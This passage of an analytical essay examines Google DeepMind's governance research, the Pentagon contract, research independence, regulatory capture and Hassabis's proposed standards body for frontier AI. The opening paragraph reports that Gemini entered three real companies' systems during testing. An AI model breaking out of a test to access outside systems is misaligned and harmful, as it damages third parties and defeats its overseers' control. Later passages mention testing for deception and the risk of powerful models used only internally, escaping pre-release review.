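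Testing can also do harm. In September 2026 Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies during tests, as The Indian Express reported that month in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. The Framework would not necessarily have prevented this. Its deployment safeguards against cyber misuse apply when Google releases a model externally, not when it tests its own model. Other parts cover high-risk internal uses, but mainly to prevent a model from undermining human control or speeding up AI research dangerously. The group helped persuade Google to test for dangerous abilities before release, and by 2026 the models were capable enough that these tests needed strong safeguards.

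### Weapons, surveillance and the Pentagon

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and several resigned. Google dropped the project. Its AI Principles, a public statement of how it would use the technology, came to include a pledge not to build weapons or surveillance technologies. In February 2025 Google removed that pledge, and Hassabis co-wrote a blog post about the change, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

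By April 2026 Google was negotiating to supply Gemini for classified military work, and hundreds of employees objected in a letter to Sundar Pichai. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported more than 580 signatures, including those of senior DeepMind researchers and more than 20 directors and vice-presidents. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) put the total above 600 on 27 April. The signatories argued that Google could not monitor how the military used its AI on classified networks cut off from the internet, so the company would have to trust the Pentagon not to use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) also quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes.

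Google signed anyway, and the agreement reportedly allows the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended such work in an internal memo on 28 April, without directly confirming that the contract existed. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" since its early days (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). Sofia Liguori, an AI research engineer at Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders.

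Employees had less power than in 2018. Fortune (2026) reported that after Project Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. The letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, still far fewer than the Maven petition.

The most detailed account of the internal opposition comes from Alex Turner, who worked on technical safety and was not in Dafoe's group. Turner wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and ways to oversee how the military used the models. He says experts in military and surveillance law praised it. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but it had led to nothing by the time Google signed. Meanwhile, senior managers had insisted that Google would not agree to such a deal.

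Turner also looked for someone the company could not risk losing. He gathered about 250 signatures for a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon over similar terms, but Turner doubts that Dean used his influence to stop Google's own contract.

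Turner left over the contract, and OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) recorded his resignation in July. Dean left in August to start a company. Turner gives him credit for that but says no public information shows that he left because of the contract.

Hassabis maintains that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies that this cannot be true, because Hassabis co-wrote the post on removing the weapons pledge. Hassabis may mean that the underlying values are the same, but Google dropped a specific promise that would have made the contract much harder to sign. A better argument for Google is that elected governments, not a supplier's staff, should decide how the military uses technology within the law. Turner answers that the law is a weak limit here, because surveillance law predates AI that can analyse so much data about so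 many people.

The contract is weak evidence about Dafoe's influence, because it is not publicly known what the group thought of it or whether anyone asked them. But it is relevant to his theory, because Google signed even though Turner had done the research, written down a solution and got it to the chief executive, whose character Dafoe had praised.

The Framework was of little use to the objectors. It covers severe harm from models that threat actors misuse or that people fail to control, and a lawful order from a government customer doesn't fit either category. Dafoe had told 80,000 Hours that testing a model is a poor way to find structural risks, just as nobody could have predicted the railway's effect on military mobilisation by examining the rails and the train. He thought governments usually needed to address such risks, but here the government was the customer asking for fewer restrictions.

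## Can the research be independent, and does it help industry shape regulation?

Dafoe's group also writes for governments, which have reason to be wary of research from a company they may regulate. Google could limit what the researchers study and publish. Even if the researchers are free and sincere, their work could lead to rules that favour Google.

### Reporting lines and publication review

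One Google DeepMind executive, Tom Lue, has been responsible for both governance research and the company's dealings with governments. Stanford's undated profile *Tom Lue* lists him as vice-president of frontier AI global affairs, overseeing the legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. He was previously DeepMind's general counsel. Google doesn't appear to have said whether this arrangement continued after the change of leadership in August 2026.

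One advantage of the arrangement is that a researcher who thinks Google should support a stricter law has a short route to Lue, who can change the company's position. But Lue must also protect Google from legal risk and argue its case to governments, so he would have a reason to delay a paper that undercut Google's position on a bill. There is no public evidence that he has done this. He may never need to, because researchers who know whom they answer to can avoid awkward subjects without being told to.

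In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that tougher vetting of papers before publication had made it harder for DeepMind's scientists to publish. The rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that would help competitors or make Gemini look bad, as relayed in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind reportedly held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

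These reports concern AI research in general. Policy papers seldom contain trade secrets, so the embargo may rarely affect them. A reluctance to publish bad news about Gemini would matter more, because the group's best-known research involves testing Gemini for dangerous abilities. The group did publish its test results for Gemini 1.0 in 2024, but that was a year before the Financial Times described the stricter rules.

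Some employees criticise Google in public under their own names. Nolan reported that Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, wrote that the restrictions in the Pentagon contract were little more than "meaningless weasel words". But Kirsch was giving a personal opinion, and a paper that carries the company's name needs its approval.

The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform started by researchers from Google and Google DeepMind, falls somewhere in between. Its disclaimer describes the essays as conversation starters that "should not be read as Google's official view". The disclaimer may give authors more freedom, since Google doesn't have to agree with them. It also lets Google take credit for thoughtful proposals without promising to act on them.

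### In-house researchers and funded academics

Companies can distort science without anyone committing fraud, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue. They describe three ways this happens to research inside a company:

- **Burying results.** Company scientists usually sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its virtual reality products. Meta said that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.
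- **Selective publishing.** Meta has published work suggesting that Facebook helps people to grieve, live longer and vote. All of this may be true, but it gives a misleading picture if the unflattering studies stay private.
- **Design bias.** Researchers can choose methods that favour a particular answer. Meta's staff used a lenient statistical threshold (p < 0.1) in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. A collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election used a much stricter one. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015 that rose to 0.076 after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers therefore treated the result as not significant, though it would have passed the test Meta used for benefits.

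Academics face different pressures. A company can fund those whose methods and interests already suit it, without interfering in their work. The favoured researchers then publish more, get promoted and become the editors and reviewers of other people's work. Companies also decide who gets their data. In the election study, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

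Most of these examples come from Meta, and none involves an in-house policy team. The closest Google case is that of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say Google fired her for refusing to retract it, while Google said at the time it had accepted her resignation.

A company could bury policy research or publish it selectively in the same way. Design bias would instead come mainly from the choice of question, because a policy paper rarely has a statistical threshold to adjust. A company's researchers could write excellent papers on international institutions for years without asking whether governments should break the company up or make it pay for the harm its models cause. The collection could be skewed even if every paper were sound. To check for this, an outsider would need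 to know which projects the company had turned down or stopped.

### The channels of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is prone to it because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the companies for it.

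Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), say regulatory capture occurs when a policy goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. In January and February 2024 they held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, and asked which kinds of influence mattered most. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

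| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and social events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through money, computing power and jobs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts or releasing only the helpful ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for technical experts and executives |
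| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, joint events and ties to journalists |

The counts measure how often experts considered a channel important, not how well it works. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, although that is what people most often mean when they accuse AI companies of capture.

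Several of the assets in Dafoe's theory could also help a company get rules that harm the public. Wei and colleagues would then call strategic insight "agenda-setting" and an adviser's standing "status". Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether an adviser has a private interest, so they have to judge advisers by the policies that result.

Dafoe held his main views before Google paid him, so his salary doesn't explain them. But companies can choose whom to employ. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry groups can support people whose sincere beliefs "happen to line up with theirs". Google would have been much less likely to hire a governance expert who thought nobody should build AGI.

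Yew and Judge make a more specific accusation in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), and name DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as one example. They argue that companies use tests of their models to steer governments towards voluntary standards. In their account, companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support their own safety policies, but describe the science as too young for detailed laws. Governments and universities then work on improving the tests, which makes the voluntary policies look more credible and gives everyone a reason to wait. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a small fire to stop a larger one.

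They count the AI Safety Fund, which Google and other developers finance, as part of this system. Dafoe's group helped set up the fund, so concerns about how companies choose academics apply to the group as well as to Google.

Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless, and they quote OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, on how young the science is. They also don't show that this argument led any legislature to weaken a law. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, which would have been difficult if nobody had worked out how to do it. Research on testing can delay a law or make one possible, depending on what the researchers ask governments to do with it.

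*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of regulatory capture in what companies send to regulators. It uses language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. We would expect more citations from businesses if they were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence.

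Businesses were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Just 38 of the 779 commenters made more than half of all such citations, and they included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

This is good evidence against one form of capture, but not the form that matters most for Dafoe's group. Anyone can submit public comments, while Dafoe's theory depends on trusted people having private access to decision-makers. Tran and colleagues also couldn't measure whether the citations affected regulators.

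*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked at influence more widely, using news articles published around major AI events. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, and compared the industry's methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. This method can find influence that journalists noticed, but a private briefing from a respected researcher would seldom make the news.

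### Would the group's proposals cost Google anything?

One way to test for bias is to ask whether the group recommends things its employer would dislike. In 2023 Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Dafoe and others, including academics and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, published "International Institutions for Advanced AI". They considered four possible bodies:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement about risks and opportunities. This would cost Google almost nothing.
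- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set international standards and might monitor whether countries followed them. This could cost Google a great deal if governments turned the standards into binding rules with inspections.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced AI. It could compete with Google or become a customer.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. Google would have to open its models to outsiders, but it would benefit from the results.

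The paper is therefore not simply a defence of Google's interests. But a company can easily tolerate research of this kind. The expensive option is the most distant, because it needs agreement between governments, and the paper explores possibilities rather than proposing a particular rule for Google to accept.

Dafoe's defenders can reply that governments need knowledge that only developers have. Wei and colleagues agree that this makes some industry participation inevitable and desirable, but they also describe the risks. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They mixed useful expertise with points that suited their employer, and a legislator may not be able to separate the two. Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise in government and paying for research independently.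 The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI might also provide some of the knowledge governments need.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that company safety frameworks are a first guess that others are invited to improve. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Its passage supports Dafoe's view that a voluntary policy can lead to law. It also fits the former staffer's suspicion that large companies like laws that codify what they already do.

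Wiblin objected that companies often say they welcome regulation but rarely back a specific law that would bind them. Google's record mostly supports him:

- **EU AI Act, 2021.** Google asked the European Union to exclude open-source software from the draft Act. It also argued that privacy technologies would make it hard to give regulators direct access to some datasets, as Yew and Judge report. The final Act has an open-source exemption with some exceptions, though this doesn't prove that Google's request caused it.
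- **California's SB 1047, 2024.** The bill would have imposed basic documentation and review requirements on the largest companies for a narrow class of models, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. Google wrote to the bill's author with concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- **Federal preemption, March 2025.** In its comments on the White House's AI action plan, Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models.
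- **EU code of practice, summer 2025.** Google signed the code, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Kent Walker warned that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe.

SB 1047 is the most damaging case. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and follow them, and Google had published its own Frontier Safety Framework only months earlier. Some objections to the bill were reasonable, including those to its liability rules. But Anthropic, which had also criticised the bill, decided after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, so a frontier developer could take a more favourable view.

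Preemption is harder to judge. A single strong federal law might protect people better than fifty state laws, and it would be easier to follow. But the United States had no comprehensive federal law on frontier models in March 2025, so blocking state laws before passing a federal one would have left developers with fewer obligations.

Google signed the EU code, which counts in its favour, since Meta refused. But the AI Act applied to Google whether it signed or not, and accepting a convenient way to comply with an existing law is different from asking for a new one. These four cases don't include advice that Dafoe's group may have given in private, so they are better evidence about Google than about the group.

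### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, shortly before he stopped running Google DeepMind, Hassabis made a more demanding proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of its funding.

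The plan has several stages:

1. The body chooses benchmarks, and any model that scores above a threshold counts as frontier-class, wherever it comes from and whether or not its weights are public. Other models are exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily share frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and look for signs of deception. Developers help to design the tests at first, but the body later creates its own and keeps them secret.
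3. Once the process has proved effective, a frontier model must pass before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers.

The last two stages could be very costly for Google, because someone outside the company could block a Gemini release in its home market. They are a much larger concession than another voluntary commitment. The slowdown power also addresses the competitive pressure that worries Dafoe, because it would cover Google's rivals too.

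One could also argue that the plan is regulatory capture. Developers would provide most of the money and help write the first tests. The voluntary stage has no end date, and Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the process works well enough to become compulsory. Until then, companies could cite the reviews to argue that Congress need not act. Read literally, "up to 30 days" also sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could share a model the day before launch.

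Some rivals might find the rules harder to follow than Google would. Hassabis wants developers to fix critical vulnerabilities after release, which is much easier for a company that runs its model on its own servers than for one that has let people download it. A slowdown could also give Google, which was behind that summer, time to catch up. But the plan exempts less capable models, so it would do little to keep out start-ups. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees dismissed the idea of regulatory barriers to entry in an industry where a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

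Who controls the funding matters more than whether it comes from industry. Yew and Judge compare AI evaluators to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had an incentive to give good ratings because the banks that wanted the ratings paid for them. A compulsory fee on every developer, which none could withhold after a bad result, would avoid much of this problem. Hassabis doesn't specify which kind of funding he means.

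Critics also thought the plan was too weak for the dangers he describes. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary that collects reactions to the essay, calls the plan far better than nothing but insufficient, partly because it starts out voluntary. Eli Tyre asked what would happen if a company never released its best model and instead used it internally to build more powerful ones. The review applies before release, so it could miss that model.

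Hassabis doesn't mention Dafoe's group, and there is no public evidence that it helped write the plan. The DeepMind Institute reprinted the essay under its usual disclaimer, so the plan does not count as Google's official view, even though the head of Google DeepMind signed it. Google would have to take a position if Congress considered a bill that set a date for compulsory testing and gave the new body the power to block a release.
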